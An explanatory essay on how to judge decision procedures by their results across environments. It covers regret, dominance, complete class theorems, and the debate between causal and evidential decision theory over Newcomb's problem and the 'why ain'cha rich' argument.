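# What makes a decision procedure good: outcomes across environments, optimality theorems and impossibility results

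## Judging a decision procedure by what its users obtain

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends on things the chooser does not control or know. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists contribute to it. Johanna Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* begins with a person wondering whether to live on a boat and sail the Caribbean for a year. The answer depends on whether the boat is seaworthy, whether the person can make a living out there, and how bad the next winter at home will be. Thoma points out that some formal structure may help the person decide, and may help an onlooker predict the decision.

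In this example, the sailor is the *agent*. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts in, here the hull, the weather, the job market in the islands and the winter back home. A description of the environment must be detailed enough to determine the outcome each possible agent would obtain. A *policy* is a complete plan that gives an action for every history of observations the agent might have. The sailor's policy might be to leave in November, turn back if the bilge fills during the first week, fly home if the savings fall below $2,000, and so on for every other contingency. A *decision procedure* is a rule or algorithm that takes a description of the situation and returns an action. "Weigh each outcome by its probability and take the option with the best average" is a decision procedure, and so is "do whatever my sister did".

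One way to judge a decision procedure is by the results its users get. A single good result is weak evidence, since a foolish rule can succeed once. Results across many environments are better evidence. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies idealized agents mathematically with a view to AI safety, have used this idea to define when a problem is solved.

### A standard and a test for a solution

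In *Desiderata for a mathematical theory of decision-making*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls a procedure "good", roughly, if an agent that decides by it gets "highly-valued outcomes in as many settings as possible". On this view, the problem is solved when there are theorems that either give optimal agents or show that none can exist, for various formal models of the agent, the class of problems and the criterion of optimality. Proving that no procedure of a stated kind can meet a stated criterion therefore counts as success, because it settles that version of the question as fully as finding the optimal procedure would.

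In *Index of some decision theory posts*, Benson-Tilsen presents the list as a draft. Its subject is "bounded rational agents in general environments", where "bounded" means having limited time and memory. He thinks people could plausibly build capable AI systems that serve human aims without any deeper theory of decisions. Outcomes are one of his standards, but he also keeps a separate heading for philosophically sound decision-making, where the test is whether people can analyse an agent's design and explain, persuasively and accurately, whether it acts for reasons they would endorse.

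His wording of the standard leaves some things unspecified, which he lists. One is the agent's resources, such as time, memory, information, randomness, the strength of the proof system it reasons in, and even access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary computation can settle. Another is how well the agent must do. It might have to match a particular class of rival agents, match every possible policy, or just collect a high total. A common measure is *regret*, the gap between what the agent obtained and what the best policy for that environment would have obtained.

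How well a decision procedure does also depends on the time scale and the kind of environment. An agent whose rewards approach the best possible ones in the limit may still do badly for its first million years, so a theorem about the limit doesn't guarantee good results next week. In a Cartesian environment, the agent thinks outside the world and interacts with it only through actions and observations, as a chess program does with its board. Other environments contain the agent's own hardware, or other agents who reason about it. A theorem proved for one combination of time scale and environment need not hold for another.

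### What the standard asks of an agent

High on the list is a demand about *fair problems*. A problem is fair, in Benson-Tilsen's sense, if the success of any agent in it depends only on that agent's actions. In such a problem a good agent should do as well as any policy does. (Formal work on the subject uses the word *extensional* for a problem of this sort.)

Without that restriction, the standard would be useless. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with "alphabetical decision theory", a rule that tells the agent to pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet. The rule does badly almost everywhere, but it does very well in a world where a reliable predictor rewards exactly the agents that follow it and punishes all others. In that world, an agent who reasons carefully and happens to choose the same action as the alphabetical agent is still punished.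 Because the two agents act identically, the quality of their choices can't explain the difference in their outcomes. A world can be designed in the same way to favour any decision theory, so success in such a world shows only which theory the designer chose to reward.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that dilemmas of this kind are unfair. But they deny that it is unfair to reward agents for a prediction of what they will *do*, because any agent can get the reward by predictably doing the right thing, whatever its reasoning. People disagree about exactly where to draw the line between fair and unfair dilemmas.

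Benson-Tilsen extends the demand to problems that are fair except that they penalize the agent for using time and memory. An agent should answer a computational question about as quickly as anyone could, and he considered this problem mostly open when he wrote. An agent should also account for the effects of its thinking on the world. For example, it should not think so hard that its circuits overheat. He knew of no general theory that covers this. Reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards, corrects some such faults. But if an action crashes the machine and interrupts training, the agent never receives the negative signal, so the worst outcomes are missing from its training data.

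Two further requirements conflict. The first is that the agent should not get stuck with false beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently. Benson-Tilsen's example is an agent convinced that taking a $10 bill will bring on a swarm of bees. It never takes the bill, so it never finds out that there are no bees. Reinforcement learners generally correct such beliefs by exploring, that is, by sometimes trying actions that look inferior. The second requirement is that the agent should not explore dangerously, because an agent that tries everything will eventually try an action that ruins it.

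Careful calculation does not resolve the conflict. Suppose that pressing an untried button either raises the agent's income by 1 a day for 1,000 days or causes a loss of 10,000, and let *q* be the agent's probability for the loss. Pressing is worthwhile when 1,000(1 − *q*) exceeds 10,000*q*, or when *q* is below 1/11 (about 9%). An agent that wrongly sets *q* at 20% will never press a harmless button, while one that wrongly sets it at 1% will press a ruinous one. Both agents apply the same sound formula for the value of information, but with a wrong probability. Benson-Tilsen makes the general point that the calculation may rest on bad reasoning that only exploration could correct, and that the agent may be unable to see this with the same faulty reasoning.

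The list also includes agents who coordinate with copies of themselves, cooperate with cooperative strangers and give blackmailers as little leverage as possible. He treats them all as cases of one key open problem, how to act well when parts of the environment reason about the agent.

"As many settings as possible" leaves open which settings count. Benson-Tilsen wanted an agent to act sensibly even in exotic environments, such as those with time travel or infinite computing power, but rated this as not very important. A commenter disagreed, arguing that such worlds, if they exist, might hold so much more value than ordinary ones that what an agent can achieve there outweighs everything else, and that an agent that wrongly believed this could throw away most of what it might have achieved here. They disagree about how much weight each environment should get. Benson-Tilsen also lists making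 the correct trade-offs between environments, which means doing well where an environment is more likely, more important or easier to influence.

### Comparing results across environments

Trade-offs can be unavoidable even with only two environments, E1 and E2, and three procedures, A, B and C. Suppose users of A obtain 10 in E1 and 0 in E2, users of B obtain 6 and 5, and users of C obtain 0 and 7.

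| Procedure | E1 | E2 | Average, weights 0.8/0.2 | Average, weights 0.5/0.5 | Average, weights 0.2/0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **8.0** | 5.0 | 2.0 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | **5.5** | 5.2 | **4** |
| C | 0 | 7 | 1.4 | 3.5 | **5.6** | 10 |

The least controversial way to compare procedures is *dominance*. One procedure dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Nobody has a reason to prefer a dominated procedure. Here, each of the three procedures does better than each of the others in some environment, so dominance doesn't rule out any of them.

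A *weighted average* always gives a ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. If E1 has weight *p* and E2 has weight 1 − *p*, then A averages 10*p*, B averages 5 + *p* and C averages 7 − 7*p*. C is best when *p* is below 1/4, B when *p* is between 1/4 and 5/9, and A when *p* is above 5/9. Someone who thinks E1 has a 60% chance of being the real environment will therefore choose A, while someone who thinks it has a 50% chance will choose B, even though both have calculated correctly.

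*Worst-case regret* needs no weights. It ranks procedures by their largest shortfall from the best result available in each environment. The best results are 10 in E1 and 7 in E2. A falls short by 0 in E1 and 7 in E2, B by 4 and 2, and C by 10 and 0, so B ranks first. The ranking depends on which procedures are compared, even though the criterion seems to avoid the argument over probabilities. This is why Benson-Tilsen's blank about the comparison class matters. If we add a fourth procedure, D, whose users obtain 0 in E1 and 20 in E2, the best result in E2 rises to 20. B's largest shortfall becomes 15 and C's becomes 13, so C now ranks above B, although users of both obtain what they did before.

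Dominance and weighting are more closely connected than the table suggests. In *Complete Class*, Abram Demski works through a theorem that applies when there are finitely many possible worlds and actions, and the agent can choose at random between actions. Under these conditions, every undominated rule is best under some weighting of the worlds, and every rule that is best under a weighting with no zeros is undominated.

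The result depends on the option to randomize. In Demski's example, one action is worth 2 in each of two worlds, a second is worth 1 and 10, and a third is worth 10 and 1. Neither the second nor the third dominates the first, but a coin toss between them does, because it is worth 5.5 on average in both worlds. The proof is geometric. Each rule is represented by a point whose coordinates are its results in the various worlds. Randomizing between two rules can achieve any point on the straight line between them, so the achievable points form a convex set. If a rule is undominated, no achievable point lies in the region that would improve on it. A straight line (a hyperplane, if there are more than two worlds) can then separate that region from the achievable set, and the slope of the line gives the weights under which the rule is best.

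Procedure B passes this stricter test. A random mixture of A and C matches B's 6 in E1 only if it uses A at least 60% of the time, and it then averages at most 2.8 in E2, where B obtains 5. The theorem therefore guarantees that some weights favour B, in this case those between 1/4 and 5/9. It does not establish whether those are the right weights to use.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni (2024) criticise the frequent proposal to adopt whichever decision theory "wins". They argue that, on any reading of the word, winning either leaves a very wide range of beliefs and decisions open or substitutes some goal that the agent does not ultimately care about. Avoiding dominated plans shows only that an agent's behaviour fits some *prior*, a set of weights on possible environments before any observation. The prior that fits after the fact may be one that the agent would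 never endorse.

Theorems about low long-run regret typically assume that the agent can keep trying. This assumption fails if the environment contains a *trap*, a part with low reward that the agent cannot leave. A good track record is also not enough to justify a method. Going with one's gut may work for judging people and fail for picking stocks, so applying it to a new problem requires beliefs about why it worked before. Justifying those beliefs by a track record too would start a regress. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that part of the justification must come from principles that people accept on other grounds, such as Occam's razor, which gives less weight to more complicated hypotheses.

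A commenter objected that such principles are pragmatic too, since people would drop any of them that tended to give wrong conclusions. The post already contains an answer from Yudkowsky. The hypothesis that Occam's razor worked until a certain date and then stopped fits the past record as well as the hypothesis that it keeps working. We reject the first hypothesis because it is more complicated, so an argument from the razor's track record presupposes the razor.

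The complaint seems right against anyone who offers "it wins" as a complete argument. It is a weaker objection to Benson-Tilsen's test, because that test requires a researcher to specify the criterion, among other things, before proving a theorem. Even so, a reader who disagrees with the weights, or thinks regret is the wrong measure, can accept the proof of optimality and still reject the procedure.

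### Which act is rational, and which algorithm to build

People who design artificial agents naturally judge the decision procedure itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that how machines make decisions matters more as the machines become more capable and autonomous, and they look for an idealized procedure that real systems could approximate. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a centre of agent foundations research. Academic philosophers usually ask a different question, and the two groups have often failed to address each other's arguments.

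In November 2019, MIRI researcher Buck Shlegeris answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. A reader asked why academic experts seemed sceptical of the decision theories that MIRI favoured. Shlegeris guessed that academics care less about which theory would lead to good outcomes if someone built an intelligent agent that used it.

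A participant sympathetic to causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value, then distinguished two meanings of CDT. It can be a *criterion of rightness*, a claim about what makes an act rational, or a decision procedure, a process that an agent runs. The participant leaned towards CDT as a criterion but thought that nobody should build AI systems that consistently act on it.

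This is consistent because building an agent is itself an act, and by CDT's criterion, the builder should build whatever will have the best effects. Suppose a firm installs a negotiating program that rejects every offer below $500, and its trading partners know this and nearly always offer $500. One day a partner makes a final offer of $400, and the program rejects it. The firm had good reason to install the program, but the rejection still cost it $400, and someone can coherently hold that the installation was rational and the rejection was not. The same pattern appears in utilitarianism, whose defenders often say that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare but advise people against calculating welfare at every turn. Moral philosophers call a criterion *self-effacing* when it recommends that people not use it as their decision procedure.

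Another participant, who shared MIRI's outlook, thought the separation was overdrawn. This participant held that the question of what makes a decision good is the same for a brain and a machine, much as the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator. If, by CDT's own standard, its followers should give it up, that counts against CDT. The first participant agreed that this was some evidence against CDT but saw a worse fault in the rival criterion, which rates an act by whether the best overall policy includes it. That criterion sometimes requires an act that is certain to leave the agent worse off at the moment of acting, as rejecting the $400 does. The first participant thought no criterion could avoid both faults.

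A third contributor compared the situation to Arrow's theorem, the proof that no voting system has every property one would want, and asked whether anything remained to dispute once both sides agreed on which acts make things worse and which policies do better. The CDT sympathizer thought the two sides could still dispute which criterion is correct, but admitted to having little more than an intuition to support this. Benson-Tilsen's standard applies to procedures. The firm could use a theorem of the kind he asks for to decide which program to install, and both sides could accept that theorem while still disagreeing about the $400.

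## Newcomb's problem: does ending up richer show a better decision?

The dispute over the $400 has an older and much better-known form. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

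| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor forecast, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. (Dominance here compares acts across the possible states of one problem, not procedures across environments.) Yet nearly all one-boxers leave with $1,000,000, while nearly all two-boxers leave with $1,000.

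Dominance reasoning can go wrong when it treats a result as settled that the choice could still affect. For example, a student would be wrong to conclude that he shouldn't study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail, since studying would make a pass more likely. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is settled before the agent chooses, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough to make the dominance argument sound.

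Two people with very similar minds can face a version of the puzzle, without any superhuman predictor, when each decides alone whether to cooperate with the other. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but each one's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate too.

### How the two theories value an act

Under CDT, an agent should two-box. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its being chosen, which is one-boxing. Both theories average over an act's possible outcomes, and they differ only in the probabilities used as weights.

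Let *A* be an act. Let *K* range over the ways things might be that the act cannot influence, which in Newcomb's problem means whether the million is in the box. Let *u*(*A*, *K*) be the value of doing *A* when *K* holds. The formulas in Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, are then:

- EDT: *V*(*A*) = Σ P(*K* | *A*) × *u*(*A*, *K*)
- CDT: *U*(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) × *u*(*A*, *K*)

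The sums run over every *K*. EDT uses P(*K* | *A*), the probability of *K* given that the agent does *A*, so it rates an act higher if the act is a sign of a good state. CDT uses the unconditional probability P(*K*), so it counts only what the act brings about.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. These are also the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers when many people play. EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

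Let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*.

Some philosophers deny that EDT favours taking one box. Ellery Eells argued that an agent's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction. An agent who knows those beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from the choice, so P(*K* | *A*) is the same for both acts and EDT also recommends two-boxing. The argument from riches assumes the more common view that EDT users take one box.

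### The argument from riches

Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, took his title from a taunt that one-boxers aimed at two-boxers like him: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, turned the taunt into an argument, which runs as follows:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
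3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

One-boxers conclude that if everyone knows one-boxing does better on average, then one-boxing is the rational choice. Two-boxers accept that one-boxing averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, but they deny that this makes one-boxing rational. Some of them also object to the sense of "does better" used in the argument.

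Wells warns against stating the argument in terms of expected return. The expected return on an act, given that the agent chooses it, is the same quantity as *V*, the value that EDT assigns, so adding the premise that rational agents maximize this return assumes EDT. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, in which EDT users end up richer than CDT users in Newcomb's problem because EDT gives better advice. This version fails if another explanation is better.

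### The reply that two-boxers never had the chance

Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had when they chose. He quoted Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had concluded that a good predictor who richly rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis preferred to call such people "pre-rewarded", since their act does not cause the reward. James Joyce later gave the same reply as Lewis.

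Wells supports it with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but the opaque one contains the million if an observer judged that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and makes about $1,000,000 each time. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes every month and makes about $1,000 each time. Blue's wealth doesn't show that Blue chooses well, because Blue gives up $1,000 every month and is rich only because of the observer's policy. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan and leaves the million for people with a neural property that one-boxers usually have. Wells argues that one-boxers are rich for the same kind of reason as Blue.

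Bluecomb shows that average winnings can mislead, but not that they do so in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent's choice is evidence about the money. In Bluecomb, Blue already knows the colour of Blue's eyes, so taking one box gives Blue no further evidence about the money, and EDT recommends taking both. The cases also differ under Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction between fair and unfair dilemmas. Newcomb's problem is fair because any agent can get the million by predictably acting in a certain way, which isn't possible in Bluecomb.

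Arif Ahmed argues against the reply, which he calls the "opportunity defence", by comparing it with Frankfurt cases. In these cases, a person acts without interference, but a hidden intervener would have prevented any other act. Advocates of such cases typically claim that the intervener leaves the person no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that nobody who accepts this claim can use the opportunity defence.

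### Why Lewis called it a standoff

Lewis hoped to show that even one-boxers must admit that a predictor could make irrational people rich and leave rational people poor, but he found that they don't have to.

He imagines the predictor announcing that it will now leave the million exactly when it expects the agent to choose an act that EDT rejects. Suppose EDT rejects one-boxing. The predictor then leaves the million for one-boxers, which makes one-boxing excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it after all. The same reversal occurs if EDT rejects two-boxing. If EDT rates the acts equally and rejects neither, the predictor never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then $1,000 better, so EDT doesn't rate them equally. Every case leads to a contradiction, so the predictor can't do what it announced.

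A CDT user can therefore know, while choosing, that the predictor has attached a large reward to the act CDT forbids. An act that EDT forbids can bring an EDT user such a reward only if the reward is unexpected, because expecting it would make EDT favour the act. It is consistent for one-boxers to believe that getting rich is a sign of choosing well and for two-boxers to deny it.

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post about Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Wolfgang Schwarz traces the deadlock to disagreement about when two people face the same choice. Comparing their results is informative only if they do. In his example, a host serves better dinners to guests with a record of endorsing CDT. The better dinners are no more evidence for CDT than the alphabetical agents' rewards were for their rule.

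Ahmed counts people as facing the same choice when they have the same information at the time of choosing, and one-boxers do better when people are grouped this way. Schwarz also requires all the relevant facts outside their control to be the same, including the contents of the opaque box, and two-boxers then do better by $1,000. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his grouping without begging the question, and he thinks Ahmed can't justify his either. He concludes that arguments of this type always beg the question.

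The same disagreement affects Benson-Tilsen's test, because whoever applies it has to decide what belongs to the environment. If the environment consists of the predictor and its rule for filling the box, one-boxing agents get more, and a two-boxer has a regret of about $979,000. If the environment includes the sum already in the box, taking both boxes is the best policy whatever that sum is, and a one-boxer has a regret of $1,000.

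The two sides agree about what to do before the prediction is made. Schwarz says that anyone who could decide at that stage how they will choose should become a one-boxer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of CDT on which it is rational to develop a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational, much as the firm could be right to install the program that rejects $400.

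### Riches received and riches created

Two-boxers who reject the argument still need to explain how choosing well relates to doing well. Dmitri Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops an explanation through a dialogue between Erica, who took one box and won a million, and Chloe, who took both and won a thousand. The predictor in their game show is 90% reliable.

Chloe first proposes that an act is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the long run of games that someone who chooses the act should expect. This rule condemns one-boxing, but it also condemns both choices in a game with two doors. There the predictor puts $100 behind whichever door it expects the player not to open, and it is right 80% of the time. A player who always opens the black door averages $20, while the white door would have averaged $80 in those same games. The same holds with the colours exchanged.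 Chloe then tries randomizing between the options, but she can make sense of her expected winnings only by pretending that the predictor can't foresee her picks, even though she knows it can.

Her final proposal drops the search for a shared series of games. It credits an act with the difference it makes to the player's wealth, not with the total. For a choice between *A* and a single alternative *B*, the wealth that *A* creates is

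Σ P(*K* | *A*) × [*u*(*A*, *K*) − *u*(*B*, *K*)].

The formula combines parts of both theories. It uses EDT's conditional probabilities but counts only the money that the choice causes the player to gain or lose. Chloe tests it on the boxes, the doors and a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if it expected X. This predictor is right 90% of the time.

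| Game | Act | Average winnings | Average wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Take one | $900,000 | −$1,000 |
| Boxes | Take both | $101,000 | +$1,000 |
| Doors | Open either | $20 | −$60 |
| Envelopes | Take X | $10 | −$10 |
| Envelopes | Take Y | $20 | −$70 |

The rule favours two-boxing. It permits either door, since both doors waste the same amount. In the envelope game it requires X, although people who take Y end up with twice as much. Chloe accepts this because she thinks the money in the envelopes is a kind of inheritance, and nobody would call an heir a wise investor just because he is rich.

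Erica isn't persuaded. She says her series of games is full of millions because she gave up a thousand dollars. Chloe answers that giving up the thousand didn't cause the predictor to leave anything. Erica agrees, but thinks her choice deserves the credit just for being evidence of the million. Gallow gives two-boxers a coherent link between rationality and money, but that link depends on a causal notion of credit that one-boxers reject.

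### Games in which EDT users end up poorer

Some two-boxers went further and looked for cases in which EDT users end up poorer. Frank Arntzenius proposed a series of bets on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, of which the Yankees win 90%. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor reveals whether the bet will win. If it will win, betting on the Red Sox wins $2 instead of $1. If it will lose, betting on the Red Sox loses $1 instead of $2. EDT users therefore always bet on the Red Sox and lose an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius argued that CDT users always bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents a game.

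Ahmed and Price replied that the example is subtly incoherent, and that it averages over the wrong population of bets. Red Sox bettors do better than Yankees bettors both among people who hear that they will win and among people who hear that they will lose. Schwarz thinks this defence shows that the argument from riches assumes EDT, because "foreseeably better" then has to mean better by conditional probabilities, given what the agent knows when choosing. Wells objects to the example on the ground that CDT users can't count on always backing the Yankees. A CDT user who hears that the bet will lose, and who expects to bet on the Yankees, has reason to switch to the Red Sox.

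Wells's own case, which he calls Newcomb Coin Toss, gives everyone the same financial prospects. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, so paying is plainly a waste. A predictor, having forecast whether the agent will pay, then sets a light by the following rule:

- If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free, the light is on.
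- If the box contains the invoice and the predictor expects the agent to pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

The agent can look at the light before deciding, at no cost, or pay a fee of $2,000 to decide without looking. With a perfect predictor, EDT gives the following values before any fee:

| What the agent knows | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
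|---|---|---|
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Nothing about the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on and the agent pays, the predictor presumably expected this, and a box with an invoice would have had its light off. So paying is a sign that the cheque is there. If the light is off and the agent takes the box for free, the box must contain the invoice. An EDT user who looks will therefore pay for the box whether the light is on or off, but before looking would prefer to take it for free. The values are consistent because the light is off three-quarters of the time for people who pay, and on three-quarters of the time for people who don't.

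An EDT user who foresees this pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, then takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT user looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Both have the same odds on the toss that fills the box. Wells concludes that EDT is false.

One defence of EDT is that its users lose only because they can't commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells answers that CDT users can't commit in advance either and still make money, so this inability doesn't explain why EDT users do worse.

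Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which EDT users do worse. He extracts four problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT users do at least as well as CDT users in each. He also offers a case in which CDT users have the same opportunities as EDT users and end up worse off. He mainly objects that the agents aren't in the same situation when they decide about the fee. An EDT user expects to apply EDT to the light and a CDT user expects to apply CDT, and these beliefs are relevant to whether looking is a good idea.

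The complaint describes a real difference, but it also applies to the argument Ahmed wants to keep. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that in Newcomb's problem a CDT user expects the opaque box to be empty and an EDT user expects it to be full. If different expectations about one's own choices make a comparison unfair, the comparison between one-boxers and two-boxers is unfair too.

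Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Ahmed about Wells's case but use a different case to turn the argument from riches against EDT. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, John sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red as well. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice each time he sees red.

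Paying can't affect the coin. But if John is a payer, the red light in front of him may be one he bought in the first round, so it is a weaker sign of tails. In a version where one flash is bright and the other dim, a payer who sees red has an 86.7% chance of torture, and a non-payer who sees red has a 90% chance. Under EDT, he should therefore pay. Yet the captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers, so the payers have only lost money. Ahmed and Price's four-step argument now implies that EDT commits John to the foreseeably worse option. An EDT defender could count moments of seeing red instead of prisoners, but torture follows a smaller share of the payers' moments only because payers buy themselves extra red lights.

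### Weatherson's coin-and-signal game

Weatherson's own example avoids Ahmed's complaint by making EDT users and their rivals hold the same beliefs at the point where they choose differently. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and publicly announces Up or Down. A demon, who hasn't seen the coin, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The demon scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The player's payoffs are as follows:

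| Coin | Player announces | If the demon guesses heads | If the demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the game starts, the demon predicts the player's whole plan, meaning what the player will announce after heads and what after tails. Its predictions are almost perfectly accurate, and nothing the player does causes them. If the predicted plan has different announcements for heads and tails, the demon infers how the coin landed from what it hears. If the predicted plan has the same announcement for both, the demon learns nothing and guesses by tossing its own coin. It does the same if the player announces something outside the predicted plan.

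After heads every player should say Up, since the worst result of Up is 40 and the best result of Down is 0. The demon knows this. After tails, the player's expected payoff depends on what the demon predicted for tails:

| Player announces after tails | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

If the demon predicted Up, it guesses at random. Up then pays the average of 40 and 28, which is 34, and Down pays the average of 0 and 44, which is 22. If the demon predicted Down, it takes Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails, and guesses accordingly. Up then pays 40 and Down pays 44.

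Since the demon is almost always right, EDT users in effect compare a correctly predicted Up, worth 34, with a correctly predicted Down, worth 44. They therefore say Down after tails. Their announcements reveal how the coin landed, so they get 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42.

CDT has no single answer here. It favours an act that is better whatever the demon predicted, but Up is better if the demon predicted Up, and Down is better if it predicted Down. Weatherson sorts the versions of CDT into four groups. Those of Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson agree with EDT in such cases, so they also recommend Down. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either act. Joyce's answer depends on how likely the player initially thinks each act is. Gallow, Ralph Wedgwood, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett favour Up. By Gallow's measure, Up gains 34 − 22 = 12 over Down if the demon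 predicted Up, while Down gains only 44 − 40 = 4 over Up if it predicted Down.

A player who follows Gallow's theory therefore says Up however the coin lands, so the demon has to guess at random. The four possible outcomes are equally likely, and the average payoff is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127, about three times what EDT users get.

Ahmed's complaint does not apply to this result. After tails, players of both kinds believe that they would have said Up after heads and that the demon knew it. They have the same evidence about the coin and the payoffs but choose differently.

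### A payoff that settles the comparison but not the choice

After tails, EDT users do better, getting 44 while users of Gallow's theory average 34. EDT users' whole disadvantage comes after heads, when both kinds of player say Up. The EDT user then gets 40, because the demon can read their announcement. The demon can't read the announcement of someone using Gallow's theory, so that player gets 40 or 400 with equal probability, an average of 220.

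Weatherson brings this out by replacing the 400 with a variable, *x*. As long as *x* is above 0, both theories still recommend Up after heads. After tails the player can no longer obtain *x*, so it has no effect on what either theory recommends there. EDT users average 42 for every value of *x*, because they never receive it. Users of Gallow's theory average

(40 + *x* + 40 + 28)/4 = (108 + *x*)/4.

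This equals 42 when *x* is 60. The argument from riches favours Gallow's theory if *x* is 61 and EDT if *x* is 59. But the theories disagree only about what to do after tails, and changing *x* changes nothing about that choice.

As Weatherson says, the example doesn't refute EDT. It doesn't support Gallow's theory either, because that theory's users still end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Neither theory does better in both Newcomb's problem and the game with 400, so ranking them by results requires deciding how much each game counts. Weatherson argues that a higher average in one problem means little if the order is reversed in another.

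EDT and Gallow's theory both judge a choice by the outcomes still available when the agent makes it, which Weatherson, following Peter Hammond, calls being consequentialist. The average winnings of a theory's users instead show which theory it would have been best to adopt before the game began. Weatherson concludes that EDT defenders who appeal to those winnings rely on a standard that their own theory doesn't apply when the player has to choose after tails. This seems to me a serious problem for the argument as Ahmed and Price use it. Weatherson thinks the problem probably extends to every consequentialist theory, but he hasn't proved that.

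Despite this result, someone choosing a whole plan, or choosing which procedure to install in a player, can still use average winnings as a measure. Before the coin lands, the best plan is to say Up however the coin lands if *x* is above 60, and to say Up after heads and Down after tails if *x* is below 60. An agent who chose plans this way would switch at 60, exactly where the plan with the higher average winnings changes. Weatherson exempts non-consequentialist theories from his argument, though he doubts them for other reasons, particularly cases in which a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake.

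## Functional decision theory and other theories chosen for their success

If average winnings show which theory it would have been best to adopt, one could call an act rational when that theory recommends it, even if another act would yield more at the moment of choosing. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends this standard and sets out a way to test theories against it.

### Testing theories like drugs

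Greene thinks decision theory should work like pharmaceutical research. A drug researcher varies the drug, which is the *independent variable*, and measures the state of the disease, which is the *dependent variable*. In decision theory, the dependent variable would be the average outcome, and thought experiments would take the place of clinical trials. But the theorist has to decide whether to vary the agent's act or the theory the agent uses to choose it.

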